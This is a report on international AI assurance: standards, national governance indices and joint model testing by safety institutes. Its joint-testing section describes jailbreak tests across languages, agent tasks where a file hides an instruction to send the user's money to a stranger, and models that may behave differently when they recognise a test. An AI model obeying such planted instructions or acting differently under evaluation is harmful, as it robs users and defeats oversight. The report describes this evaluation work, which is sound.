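Standards bodies take years to reach consensus, while developers release new models every few months. The crosswalks show how easily documents fall behind. The one for ISO/IEC 42001 uses the final draft instead of the published standard. The table in *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 and NIST AI RMF* (2025), from the US standards committee INCITS, also refers to a draft. Tesseract Academy, a consultancy, points out that ISO/IEC 42006 came out 19 months after the standard it supports, so the first certifiers worked without AI-specific rules.

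David Bell of the British Standards Institution told the same summit that AI "is testing the system like nothing else ever has". White also notes that some EU organisations say they cannot comply effectively with the AI Act without the promised standards.

One response is to put only slow-changing matters into formal standards. Some of the practitioners Dias interviewed thought that international standards should concentrate on professional expertise and transparency, and leave out particular methods and thresholds. Such a standard would last longer, but two assessors could follow it and still produce results that can't be compared. Brundage and colleagues instead suggest that a certificate should name the model version and settings it depends on, and lapse or drop to a lower level when they change. Developers update their models so often that this would need automated monitoring, and there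 is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new review.

Formal standards could set the rules for assessors, with the tests kept in a separate catalogue that experts update several times a year. Crosswalks would then need to give the version number and date of both the standard and the catalogue.

### Countries that lack assessors

All of this assumes that a country has assessors. Drawing partly on interviews with 20 practitioners, Dias describes a wide gap between richer and poorer countries. Certification bodies in many developing countries lack the money and staff to add AI to their work. Training is expensive, and skilled people often leave for better pay abroad.

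Testing is also expensive. One broad academic evaluation of 30 language models took about 19,500 hours of processing on specialised chips and $38,000 in fees for access to commercial models. Renting the most powerful chips through one cloud service costs up to $64,000 a month. Only 33 countries host data centres that can train or run AI.

Dias puts initial public funding for AI trust and safety at about $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil, compared with $65 million for the UK's institute in 2025. The comparison is rough because it sets national allocations against a single institute's budget, but the gap is too large for that difference to explain.

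A country that accepts foreign assessments may miss local problems, because the tests were designed elsewhere. One bias benchmark, for example, omits caste. To adapt it, researchers in India had to rewrite its questions, have people check them, translate them into seven languages, and devise new measures. Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian group, wrote more than 1,000 Hindi prompts on hate speech and sex-related crimes with social workers, journalists and others, whose local knowledge would be hard to get from an auditor in London or San Francisco.

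International rules could widen the gap. Dias warns that accreditation may drive local assessors out of business if it requires expensive credentials. According to one interviewee, the companies that buy assurance in developing countries are already mainly those with international clients, because of foreign requirements such as the EU's AI Act. Developing countries have had little say in these arrangements. A 2024 UN survey found that 118 countries were party to none of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN, and that seven countries were party to all of them.

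Dias suggests that governments without the resources to test models could start by checking companies' procedures and assessors' qualifications, and by using free testing tools from the UK and Singapore. Singapore has also tried combining local knowledge with foreign skills through its AI Assurance Pilot, which matched 17 organisations that use AI with 16 specialist testers from nine places. In one pairing, a testing company based in Canada and Sweden worked with a Taiwanese recruitment firm to adapt international methods to Southeast Asian requirements. According to MLex's *Singapore publishes testing report, starter kit for generative AI apps* (2025), IMDA used the results to write a step-by-step guide for developers on risks such as invented facts and leaked data. The pilot tested applications, which suits countries that mostly build on other people's models. But testing applications gives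 these countries no access to the underlying models, so they still depend on what developers, or the few governments with well-funded institutes, decide to share about them.

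## Indices that score and rank countries

A composite index ranks countries by giving each a single score, whereas coded tables and crosswalks take hours to read and leave the reader to decide which country does best. Researchers calculate the score by combining many indicators, such as AI laws, data centres and poll results. Several organisations now publish AI indices, but most are designed to measure how ready a country is to use or develop AI. Only a small part of any score concerns checks on general-purpose models.

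### From indicators to a score

To build an index, researchers first choose indicators of what they want to measure. They fill gaps in the data with estimates, because few indicators cover every country. They then rescale the indicators so that, for example, they can combine a budget in dollars with a yes-or-no answer about a law. Finally, they give each indicator a weight and combine them. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), a paper on Stanford University's index, summarises OECD guidance on building indices, which stresses a coherent theory and robustness checks. A robustness check repeats the calculation with other reasonable choices to see whether the ranks change.

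Two invented countries show why they might not. Each has a score out of 100 for law, capacity and practice.

| Country | Law | Capacity | Practice | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| B | 55 | 55 | 58 | 56 | 56 |

Country A, which has a strict law but hardly any staff to enforce it, scores 90, 20 and 70, while Country B scores 55, 55 and 58. A leads on the ordinary average, 60 to 56, but B leads on the geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together. This gives ∛(90 × 20 × 70) ≈ 50 for A and ∛(55 × 55 × 58) ≈ 56 for B.

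With an ordinary average, every extra point for law makes up for a missing point of capacity. With a geometric mean, a weak component lowers the total more, and a capacity score of zero would bring a country's total to zero however good its law was. The geometric mean is more accurate if developers ignore a law that nobody enforces, but the ordinary average is defensible if most of them comply anyway.

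Changing the weights can also reverse the order. If the researchers keep the ordinary average but give capacity more than about 40 per cent of the total weight, and split the rest equally between law and practice, B overtakes A. They cannot tell from the scores alone whether capacity should count for 33 per cent or 45.

### Matching governance to development

The AGILE Index comes from a group of research institutes in Beijing. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, score 40 countries on 43 indicators, which they group into 17 dimensions and four pillars:

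- AI development level covers research, infrastructure and industry.
- Governance environment covers recorded AI incidents and the general quality of government.
- Governance instruments covers strategies, laws, public bodies, standards and international participation.
- Governance effectiveness covers public opinion, inclusion, open models and data, and research on governance.

The index rests on the principle that "the level of governance should match the level of development", so a country with a large AI industry should have stronger safeguards than one with almost none. The total score doesn't measure this match, because it is an average of the four pillars. A country with 90 for development and 40 for governance would have the same average of those two scores as a country with 65 for both, although only the second satisfies the principle. A government could also raise its total by attracting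 data centres without changing its rules.

Zeng and colleagues sort the countries into four types. They call Ireland, Israel and New Zealand "governance shortfallers" because their rules lag behind their AI development. France, South Korea and Canada are "overachievers". The US, China, Singapore and the UK score well on all four pillars, while India and South Africa score relatively low on all four. These types and the country profiles would help a ministry more than the total score does.

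For most numerical indicators, Zeng and colleagues start from a formula that gives the average country 50 points and adds or subtracts 25 for each standard deviation above or below the average. Scores cannot go below 0 or above 100. A country's score therefore depends on which other countries are in the sample, and it can fall because others improved. The two editions' total scores are hard to compare because the first, in 2024, covered only 14 countries.

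For questions about laws and institutions, a researcher searches public documents and usually awards 100 points for yes and 0 for no. A comprehensive AI law earns 100 points if it is in force and 50 if it is a published draft or has not yet taken effect. Laws "to govern or develop AI" count, so a law that only promotes the industry could earn as many points as one that requires safety tests.

When a country's figure is missing, Zeng and colleagues multiply the previous year's figure, if there is one, by the average growth across all countries. Otherwise they infer the missing score from the country's other scores in the same group. The figures for public trust in AI, for example, come from an Ipsos poll in 32 countries, so at least eight of the 40 countries ranked have estimated scores. Inferring trust from other scores assumes that countries with similar scores on other measures also have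 similar levels of public trust.

Three of the 43 indicators directly concern assurance and oversight. They record whether a country has an AI governance body, a mechanism for assessing AI's impact, and national standards and certification. None is specific to GPAI. The governance body indicator could count both the European AI Office and an advisory committee that meets twice a year.

Zeng and colleagues average scores at every level, which gives the indicators very unequal weights. The governance instruments pillar makes up a quarter of the total and has seven dimensions, so the three oversight indicators together count for about 11 per cent. The number of recorded AI incidents counts for 12.5 per cent on its own, because its pillar has only two dimensions. Research papers about governance count for 5 per cent, while having a governance body counts for 3.6 per cent. Zeng and colleagues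 give no theory of oversight to justify these weights.

The incident count also penalizes openness, because more recorded incidents lower a country's score and the number recorded depends partly on how closely journalists and researchers watch. This may be one reason why high-income countries score about the same as other countries on governance environment (averaging 71 and 72, respectively), even though they lead by 58 to 38 on governance instruments.

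China came first in 2025 and the US second. In the first edition, the US came first and China second with a score of 68.5, according to Zawya's *China emerges as leader in AI development and governance*. Zeng and colleagues attribute the US's fall mainly to a more lenient approach to legislation, such as the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI. The score therefore reflected a real change in policy, but it would not change if American institutes tested models more or less thoroughly than before.

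### Scoring readiness for AI safety

Largely the same team had already published an index more relevant to frontier AI. Zeng, Lu and colleagues' *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025) scores the same number of countries on twelve dimensions, grouped into six pillars: the governance environment, national safety institutions, legal and technical instruments, research, international participation, and preparation for existential risks (risks to humanity's survival). The US scores highest at 76.0, followed by the UK (74.6), China (72.7) and South Korea (70.3). Peru scores lowest at 15.8.

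The team found that nine of the 40 countries had a national safety institution and 17 had laws or frameworks on AI safety. China and the US each produced more than 28 per cent of the 40 countries' research papers on the subject. No government had a strategy for existential risk. For companies' strategies, the team relied on the Future of Life Institute's 2024 grades for developers. Anthropic's D+ was the highest of these grades, which covered only American, British and Chinese companies.

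Having an institution has a large effect on a country's rank. Nine countries have one, and eight of them hold the top eight places. The other, Argentina, ranks 13th, ahead of Italy, India and Switzerland, even though it joined none of the ten international activities the team counted and has no law or framework on the list. Its institution is an Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security, and the government notice the index cites for it concerns tools against cybercrime. Canada ranks seventh with an institute that was three months old when the index appeared.

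The legal instruments are even less closely related to AI safety. *Global Index for AI Safety* acknowledges that most of the laws it counts concern cybersecurity and information security. They include a South African bill from 2017 and a US bill from the 2015–16 Congress. The index omits the EU's AI Act, which had been in force for six months, and so shows Italy and Spain as having no legal instrument for AI safety. Five months later, in AGILE, the same team gave EU members full marks for the Act.

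There is also some double counting. A country that sets up a safety institute gains points for the institute and often gains more under international participation, where one of the activities is the first meeting of the international network of safety institutes.

Still, this index comes closer than AGILE to measuring oversight of GPAI, because it records whether countries have bodies that test advanced models and includes grades for the models' developers. It does not record the bodies' access, staff or results.

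### How the other indices gather their evidence

The Government AI Readiness Index, from the consultancy Oxford Insights, has the widest coverage. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2025) score 195 countries on 69 indicators to assess how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public. They assess governments largely from the outside and invite them to send evidence for the next edition. Governance is one of the index's six pillars, alongside policy capacity, infrastructure, public sector adoption, the AI industry and resilience.

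That governance pillar covers much more than oversight of GPAI. Nigeria scores 78.1 on it and Singapore 78.3, although Singapore has an evaluation institute and Nigeria's evaluation duties were still only in a bill in July 2026. The scores may fairly reflect principles and regulation in general, but they would mislead anyone who wanted to know where a model gets tested.

The OECD built its index with member governments and outside experts. The index uses 28 AI-specific indicators, drawn partly from the OECD's existing policy data, to measure how far members follow the OECD's recommendation on AI (OECD, 2026). Governance is one of five policy areas, alongside research investment, the conditions for AI businesses and users, skills, and international cooperation. The OECD states that the index is "not intended as a country ranking".

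Some OECD data come from questionnaires that governments complete. These provide facts that outsiders would miss, but only if governments respond. OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* reports that a separate OECD index of digital government has no 2025 data for Germany or the US because neither took part in the survey.

The Global Index on Responsible AI relies on local knowledge instead. According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, experts hired in 135 countries, one per country, collected more than 68,000 data points for the second edition. A local researcher can read documents in the original language and knows which agency to ask. But using one expert per country raises the same difficulty as using one coder per country.

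This index separates rules from practice better than the others do. Where a country had a framework, the experts looked for evidence of implementation and found it in 55 per cent of cases. In Africa, the implementation rate was 66 per cent for frameworks on labour and skills and 20 per cent for those on ethics and sustainability. The index mainly covers human rights, including children's rights, workers' protection and governments' own use of algorithms, so a high score shows little about tests of frontier models.

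UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology produces a country report with recommendations, not a ranking. Governments work through a long questionnaire with local experts. AGILE borrows from this method. Zeng and colleagues list a close UNESCO counterpart for 12 of their 17 dimensions, including governance bodies, but none for impact assessment or for standards and certification.

*The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) reviews nine indices and lists their indicators, so readers can count how many concern oversight.

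| Index | Countries | Main evidence | Questions on assurance or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGILE Index 2025 | 40 | Public documents, databases, polls | 3 of 43 indicators |
| Global Index for AI Safety | 40 | Public documents, databases | Institutions and instruments make up 3 of 12 dimensions |
| AI and Democratic Values Index | 80 | Written country reports | 1 of 12 questions |
| IMF AI Preparedness Index | 174 | Official statistics and surveys | None specific to AI |
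| Stanford Global AI Vibrancy Tool | 36 | Databases of papers, investment and laws | None of 42 indicators |

The Stanford tool has a pillar called "Responsible AI", but all six of its indicators count papers submitted to academic conferences. The IMF's index includes fixed telephone lines and the reliability of the post. In the AI and Democratic Values Index, one of the twelve questions is whether a country has an independent body for AI oversight, while four are whether it has endorsed an international text. Endorsing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights earns a country the same point as having an independent oversight body. CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) runs to almost 1,500 pages, and its country reports contain far more about oversight than the answers to the twelve questions.

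### How far the ranks differ

Four countries show how much depends on the choice of index.

| Country | Global Index for AI Safety | Government AI Readiness Index 2025 | Global Index on Responsible AI, second edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1st | 1st | 21st at best |
| China | 3rd | 8th | 28th at best |
| Norway | 28th | 10th | 1st |
| Ireland | 29th | 17th | 3rd |

*"At best" means that at least 20 countries have a higher published score than the US, and at least 27 than China.*

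Norway falls from 10th in the Government AI Readiness Index to 28th in the Global Index for AI Safety. The length of the lists does not explain the fall, because the top ten countries in the readiness index all appear in the safety index too. The safety index lists no safety institute, law or framework for Norway, and only one of its ten international activities, an open statement on AI risk, has a Norwegian participant. For the responsible AI index, experts looked for rules that protect people's rights and for signs that someone applies them. Norway scored 74.7 on that index, and the US scored 53.3.

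China scores well on indices that give heavy weight to research, industry and official documents. Iida and colleagues give it 91 for governance but 49 for public sector adoption. They say China is hard to measure from outside because its government discloses little and its companies work on domestic platforms, and that complete data would probably place it higher. China scores 43.6 on the responsible AI index.

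Ireland has the highest governance score of all 195 countries in the Government AI Readiness Index, at 94.6, yet Zeng and colleagues classify it as a governance shortfaller. The results differ partly because Zeng and colleagues compare Ireland's governance with its thriving AI sector, and partly because the two teams count different instruments.

Even scores for governance alone can rank countries in opposite orders. Iida and colleagues give Kyrgyzstan 31 for governance, a third of China's score, but the Global Index on Responsible AI ranks Kyrgyzstan second in Asia, ahead of South Korea, Singapore and China.

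The economist Levy Yeyati (2025), in *Are we ready for AI?*, compared seven indices and found an average correlation of 0.33 between pairs, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. AGILE had a correlation of 0.50 with the Oxford index and 0.72 with the IMF's. The Global Index on Responsible AI and Stanford's tool had a correlation of −0.44, so countries that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. The gap between a country's best and worst ranks was 61 places for India, 31 for China, 30 for Estonia and 4 for the US.

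These figures overstate the disagreement somewhat. One of the seven indices is a general index of digital development, and a country cannot rank below 36th in Stanford's tool but can rank 150th in the IMF's. Levy Yeyati also mentions differences in coverage and dates as causes. Even so, the average correlation was only 0.58 between the parts of six indices that measure innovation and research, where one would expect the definitions to be most similar.

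High agreement between indices can also mislead, because indices that use overlapping data tend to agree whether or not either measures readiness for AI. The Oxford and IMF indices had a correlation of 0.93, but Puerta Pereira's lists show that both used data on government effectiveness and internet access.

### Fragile ranks

Small differences in rank often mean very little. If the Government AI Readiness Index ranked countries by a simple average of its six pillar scores, Denmark would be fifth instead of eleventh and China twelfth instead of eighth, while the US would still be first. The published order therefore depends on some other weighting, and for countries in the middle of the top twenty, the choice of weighting affects rank more than a year of policy does.

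Ordinary mistakes can have the same effect. Oxford Insights published incorrect scores and ranks in December 2025 and replaced them in January 2026. Before the correction, The Asia Business Daily reported that South Korea was eighth and that China had overtaken it. The corrected edition ranks South Korea fifth and China eighth. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation celebrated the country's 40th place in *+14 spots in a year* (2025), but the corrected edition ranks Ukraine 41st.

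Indicators that record whether a country has a document have a different weakness. They stop distinguishing between countries once every country has one. All 40 countries in AGILE now have a national AI strategy, so that indicator no longer affects any country's rank. Stanford HAI reports that the number of countries with strategies is still growing, particularly among poorer economies. A published document can also be short-lived. Zeng and colleagues credited South Africa with a strategy in 2025, but the government withdrew its draft AI policy the following year.

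Neither AGILE nor the Global Index for AI Safety reports a test of whether countries with high scores later suffer less harm from AI. Researchers have tested a health security index this way, and the AI indices need such a test just as much.

### Who publishes the ranking

Who produces an index matters because so many of the choices in it are judgements. A Chinese national research programme and Beijing's science commission fund AGILE, and its latest edition ranks China first. This does not show bias, since Zeng and colleagues publish their scoring rules and explain why the top position changed, but readers should still check whether other reasonable rules would give the same result.

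A second Chinese index shows more clearly how these choices affect rankings. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Global AI Governance Index (2026)* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, gives equal weight to capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability. Its indicators include the supply of models with open weights, how well models handle many languages, and help with digital infrastructure for poorer countries. These are reasonable things to value, but they are also Chinese strengths. China comes first for inclusiveness and second overall, with 71.4 points to the US's 77.5. An index built on human rights and binding law will similarly favour Europe.

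Oxford Insights has commercial ties to many of the governments it ranks, because it also advises them on AI. The World Bank had far more resources for checking its figures, yet it ended its Doing Business ranking after finding irregularities in the data. A consultancy that ranks its potential clients should at least publish every indicator and weight, so that outsiders can repeat the calculation.

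### What an index can do for a government

Defenders of indices mostly agree that the rank is the least useful part. The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) argues that indices are valuable because they reveal gaps, such as a strong strategy with weak enforcement. Puerta Pereira adds that, without shared measurements, claims about progress tend to rest on anecdote. A minister who learns that their country scores 20 on a measure where a neighbour scores 80 can ask officials to explain the difference.

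Indices can also push governments to disclose more. Only 18 per cent of the countries in the Global Index on Responsible AI require disclosure of the algorithms government uses. Campaigners can cite this figure, and a government that wants a better score has to publish more. An index could encourage similar disclosure about GPAI by scoring whether an oversight body publishes how many models it has tested, what access it received and what faults it found.

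The same pressure can lead governments to waste money. Levy Yeyati warns that they "invest for the index" by writing glossy strategies, chasing patents or opening showcase institutes. Economy Middle East's *Saudi Arabia ranks first regionally, 11th globally* reported that Saudi Arabia presented its 11th place in the Global Index for AI Safety as international recognition. One of the two instruments behind its score was a law against cybercrime. Such publicity shows that governments care about their rank, but not that they change policy to improve it.

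Levy Yeyati proposes a common core of indicators with optional modules for different priorities, so that a country without AI laboratories is not judged mainly on patents. This would make scores more relevant to each country but somewhat harder to compare between countries.

The most promising use of these indices is tracking countries over time, provided the method stays the same. The Global Center on AI Governance reports that countries in the Global South covered an average of 4.7 of its topics in their national frameworks, up from 2.5 in the first edition. This increase is more informative than a change in rank because it does not depend on what other countries did. By contrast, China rose from 23rd to 8th in the Government AI Readiness Index in the year Oxford Insights changed the index's question, pillars and most of its structure, so the ranks do not show how much of the rise came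 from changes in China.

Oversight of general-purpose AI would be easier to track with a few raw figures that have fixed definitions than with a composite score. Examples are the number of filled posts in the evaluation team and the share of major models it tested before release. A fall in either figure would be visible, whereas in a composite score a new data centre could offset it.

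## Joint tests of the same model by several institutes

If the UK institute finds that a model cannot break into a simulated company network, and the European AI Office wants to rely on that finding, the Office first needs to know whether its own staff would have reached the same result with the same model. A joint test can show this in a way that statutes, crosswalks and staffing figures cannot. In a joint test, which is the closest the field has to a controlled experiment, several institutes examine the same model, so any difference in their scores comes from how they tested it or from chance. If the scores disagree, one country's assurance cannot simply replace another's.

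The international network of institutes has published three rounds of joint tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) recorded what each member did in all three and found no further round as of October 2026.

| Round | Members recorded as running models | Models | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama-3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages |
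| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Australia, UK | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in the language tests | Harmful requests in ten languages; cybersecurity |
| July 2025 | Singapore, UK, France, South Korea, Australia, EU | Identified only by letters | Agents: fraud, data leaks, cybersecurity |

Only the first round came close to the experiment described above. In the later rounds' language tests, Singapore ran the models for everyone, and most other members translated prompts and graded answers.

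### Three institutes and one model

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the first round of joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean teams each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model that all three could run. They knew that two of the three benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal much about the model, but used them to learn about their own methods.

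The GSM8K benchmark consists of mathematics problems for schoolchildren. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Their first results still differed by more than 5 percentage points. The teams exchanged code, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to different limits on answer length and differences in how their software extracted the final number. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent, compared with 96.4 for the US and 94.8 for the UK.

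Another benchmark, SQuAD2.0, consists of questions about passages of text, including some that the passage doesn't answer, to test whether the model invents an answer. The teams deliberately wrote their prompts differently. The British team used basic instructions with no examples and got a score of 73.3 out of 100. The Singaporean team added four examples and got 77.5. The American team wrote detailed instructions, asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent longer improving the prompt, and got 82.7. This time the scores differed because the model does better with more help and the teams had given it different amounts, not because anyone had made a mistake.

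Only the US ran the third benchmark, so the results compare languages rather than institutes. The model did best in English and far worse in Yoruba and Swahili, but the worked examples were all in English, which may have widened the gap.

### How other laboratories judge a disagreement

Two laboratories rarely get the same number, so they need a rule for when a difference is too large. Laboratories that analyse water, blood or steel use proficiency testing. An organiser might send fifty laboratories a bottle of water from the same batch, containing a known amount of lead. Each measures the lead by its usual method, without consulting the others, and reports a result with its uncertainty. The organiser compares each result with a reference value, which may come from an especially accurate laboratory or from the participants' pooled results. A laboratory whose result is too far from the reference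 value has to find the reason, and its accreditation may depend on fixing the problem.

One common measure is the normalised error, which divides the difference between two results by their combined uncertainty:

E = |x₁ − x₂| / √(U₁² + U₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the results, and U₁ and U₂ are their expanded uncertainties. An expanded uncertainty is usually twice the standard error, which gives a range that should contain the true value about 95 per cent of the time. The results agree if E is 1 or less. If E is above 1, they differ by more than chance would normally explain.

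Suppose two institutes run the same 200 tasks on one model, and it solves 46 per cent for one institute and 58 per cent for the other. The standard error of the first result is √(0.46 × 0.54 / 200), or about 3.5 points, so its expanded uncertainty is about 7 points. The second has almost the same uncertainty. This gives:

E = 12 / √(7² + 7²) ≈ 1.2

The institutes therefore disagree, and one should not rely on the other's result until they know why.

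This calculation simplifies by treating the two runs as independent. Both institutes used the same tasks, and a task that is hard in one laboratory will usually be hard in the other. Suppose the model solved 82 tasks in both laboratories, 10 only in the first and 34 only in the second. Accounting for this overlap reduces the expanded uncertainty of the 12-point gap from 9.9 points to about 6.4 and raises E to about 1.9, so the simple formula understated the disagreement.

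The same formula can be applied to the November 2024 scores. The pilot's write-up does not define its margins of error, but they match one standard error for benchmarks of that size, so the expanded uncertainties are twice those margins. E for the British and American scores is then about 9 on reading comprehension. On mathematics, it is about 1.0, the limit, even after the repairs, although the institutes described those results as aligned.

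Joint testing of a model differs from water testing in two ways. A model has no single true score comparable to the amount of lead in a bottle of water. The average of several institutes' scores could be too low if they all prompted the model badly, and the highest valid score may be the most informative when the question is whether a model *can* do something dangerous. The pilot teams also met every week, so their final agreement reflects joint work and may be closer than if each had reported alone.

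### Harmful requests in ten languages

The February 2025 round tested whether models refuse harmful requests as reliably in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a full English set of 699 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Members translated the prompts into nine languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, though some languages got only part of the set. Another AI model and people who knew the language both graded the answers, and the human grade counted when the two differed.

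The human graders found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Most languages did slightly worse than English, but within about 10 to 15 points. Jailbreaking was the weakest category. For at least one model, only around 50 per cent of jailbreaking answers in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili were acceptable. On privacy, however, English did worse than several other languages.

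The disagreements between graders matter more for comparing institutes. The AI grader and the human graders disagreed on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese and 15.0 per cent in Telugu, and on more than 5 per cent in six of the ten languages. The AI grader typically erred by accepting answers that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful advice.

Japan's figures show how much this can distort a safety score. Across 800 Japanese answers from the two models, people judged 111 unacceptable. The AI grader passed 59 of those 111 and rejected none that people had accepted. An institute that relied on the AI grader alone would have reported 6.5 per cent of answers as unacceptable, compared with 13.9 per cent for the human graders. The true gap may be larger, because the human graders could see the AI's verdicts, which may have influenced their own.

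Human graders also disagreed with one another. When the models gave similar advice in French and English on bypassing copyright controls, only the French grader thought it was detailed enough to act on. National law also affected the grading. Canada's team graded Cantonese answers under Canadian law, where the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has expired, so a prompt meant to test copyright infringement became harmless. Even so, Vij and colleagues attribute over 80 per cent of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers, not to the graders.

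Japan and Australia also ran some of the tests themselves, to see whether a different computing set-up would change the results. Japan's run is hard to compare with Singapore's, because the Japanese team calls the models 1 and 2, while they are labelled A and B in the main results. Some of Japan's samples were also small. On one dataset, a model gave acceptable answers to 91.7 per cent of prompts in Japanese and 89.6 per cent in English, a difference of one answer out of 48.

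### Agents that handle money and passwords

In July 2025 every member except the US took part in a round of joint testing on agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands, one on fraud and data leaks and one on cybersecurity.

In the first strand, two agents worked through 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools such as email and bank transfers. In some tasks, the user openly asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent was supposed to refuse. In others, the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. A third group contained careless requests, such as posting a batch of tweets when one included a password. The agent passed this test if it left the password out or asked the user first.

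The larger agent passed between 33 and 57 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and averaged 46 per cent. The smaller one averaged 23 per cent. These rates are much lower than in the February round, but the two rounds used different models and tasks.

A pass rate for agents also mixes safety with competence. An agent that failed an innocent task for technical reasons was marked down, while one that lacked the skill to carry out a hidden malicious instruction could pass. Canada's team saw the second effect in Farsi, where the agents often began a harmful task but could not finish it. The team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it. Two institutes could therefore report the same pass rate for opposite reasons, and Seah and colleagues recommend a separate rate for each kind of task.

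Automatic grading was less reliable than in the chat tests. Depending on the language, one AI grader disagreed with people on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In one case the AI graders treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. With errors this large, two institutes using different graders could easily report different safety scores for the same transcripts.

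### What makes the scores differ

The cybersecurity strand gives the best evidence on how test settings affect scores. The British, EU and Australian teams agreed on a standard set-up, ran two open models on 119 hacking exercises and then changed the settings one at a time. They pooled their results instead of publishing a baseline score for each institute, so the strand shows which settings matter but not whether the three teams would have got similar scores.

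Removing one of the agents' main tools had only a limited effect on performance, because the agents found workarounds, such as running system commands from inside Python. Faults in the test environment were a bigger concern. A keyword search found signs of them in 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 13 per cent of the other's. One exercise gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. An institute that corrected the name would record a higher score for the same model.

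Temperature controls how random a model's output is. On the easier set of exercises, one model's average score fell by about 39 per cent as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while the other's hardly changed. (The closing summary by Seah and colleagues swaps the two models.) South Korea found no significant effect of temperature in the fraud and data-leak tests. Institutes therefore cannot assume that a setting that didn't lower one model's scores won't lower another's.

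A length limit matters when it cuts off work that would have succeeded. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), made almost no difference, but limits on answer length in the 2024 pilot contributed to a gap of several points.

**Grading.** The grader can be a person, a program or another model, and the institutes found problems with at least one of these in each of the three rounds. Unlike most other causes, grading is fairly easy to isolate, because two institutes can grade the same transcripts and compare their grades.

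Translating a test can break it or change its content. In the agent round, some translators changed a name in the task but not in the tool that had to recognise it, so the tool failed. For the Hindi version, the Singaporean team replaced the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa with Airtel Money to make the tasks realistic. This was sensible, but it meant the Hindi and Kiswahili tests were no longer quite the same.

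### The network's best-practice document

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its members' first joint guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It is for outside evaluators who use existing tests and automatic grading. It builds on a draft from the American agency NIST, whose AI centre hosted the preparatory talks in December 2025. NIST (2026) wrote that the centre would use further talks to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement.

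The network's main rule on comparability is to grade every model the same way but choose prompts to suit the purpose of the test. Under this rule, evaluators tailor prompts to each model when measuring the best it can do, and keep the prompt fixed when comparing how models respond to it. The British score of 73 and the American score of 83 on reading comprehension could therefore both be valid measurements of different things. A government that relies on a foreign score has to find out what the foreign institute was measuring.

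Evaluators should also record the model version, the company hosting it, the sampling settings and whether safeguards were on. The host matters because companies can serve the same model differently. One might compress it to save memory, for example, which may make it weaker. Scores can vary a little even at a temperature of zero.

To stop evaluators from fitting their prompts to the test, the network suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of the tasks to improve the prompts and keeping the other 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. This is good practice, but it makes the final score less precise. In the earlier example, perhaps 50 of the 200 tasks would remain for the final score. Each institute's expanded uncertainty would double to about 14 points, and the same gap between 46 and 58 per cent would give an E of 0.6. The institutes would appear to agree because their measurements were too imprecise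 to show a difference. The network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and treats the number of tasks as more important.

The guidance does not cover attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents, studies of how much a model helps a human user, or the interpretation of results, so it lacks much of what regulators of frontier AI need. The network also has not settled whether cheaper, cut-down versions of a test are good enough, or which steps an evaluator with little money should prioritize.

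Members have begun to discuss some of these gaps. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Singapore has written on testing whole systems, France on priorities when resources are short, and Canada on what evaluators should disclose. Canada favours openness but would withhold dangerous material, such as test questions about biological weapons. Withholding it is reasonable, but other institutes cannot repeat a test they cannot see, so joint tests of the most serious risks would need a secure way to share tasks. The network plans to address AI agents next.

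The guidance also sets no limit on how far two institutes' results may differ. A proficiency round could supply one with few new procedures. An organiser would give every institute the same unpublished tasks and the same version of a model, forbid contact between institutes until all had submitted their results, and publish each institute's score and uncertainty. The 2024 pilot was close to this, except that the institutes met weekly and used public benchmarks.

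### Models that recognise a test

A result that several institutes agree on is repeatable but can still be wrong, in part because a model may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators in its guidance to report any sign that a model has recognized a test. The Network adds that the absence of such signs does not prove that a model is unaware, and that there is not yet a good way to measure awareness that a model does not express.

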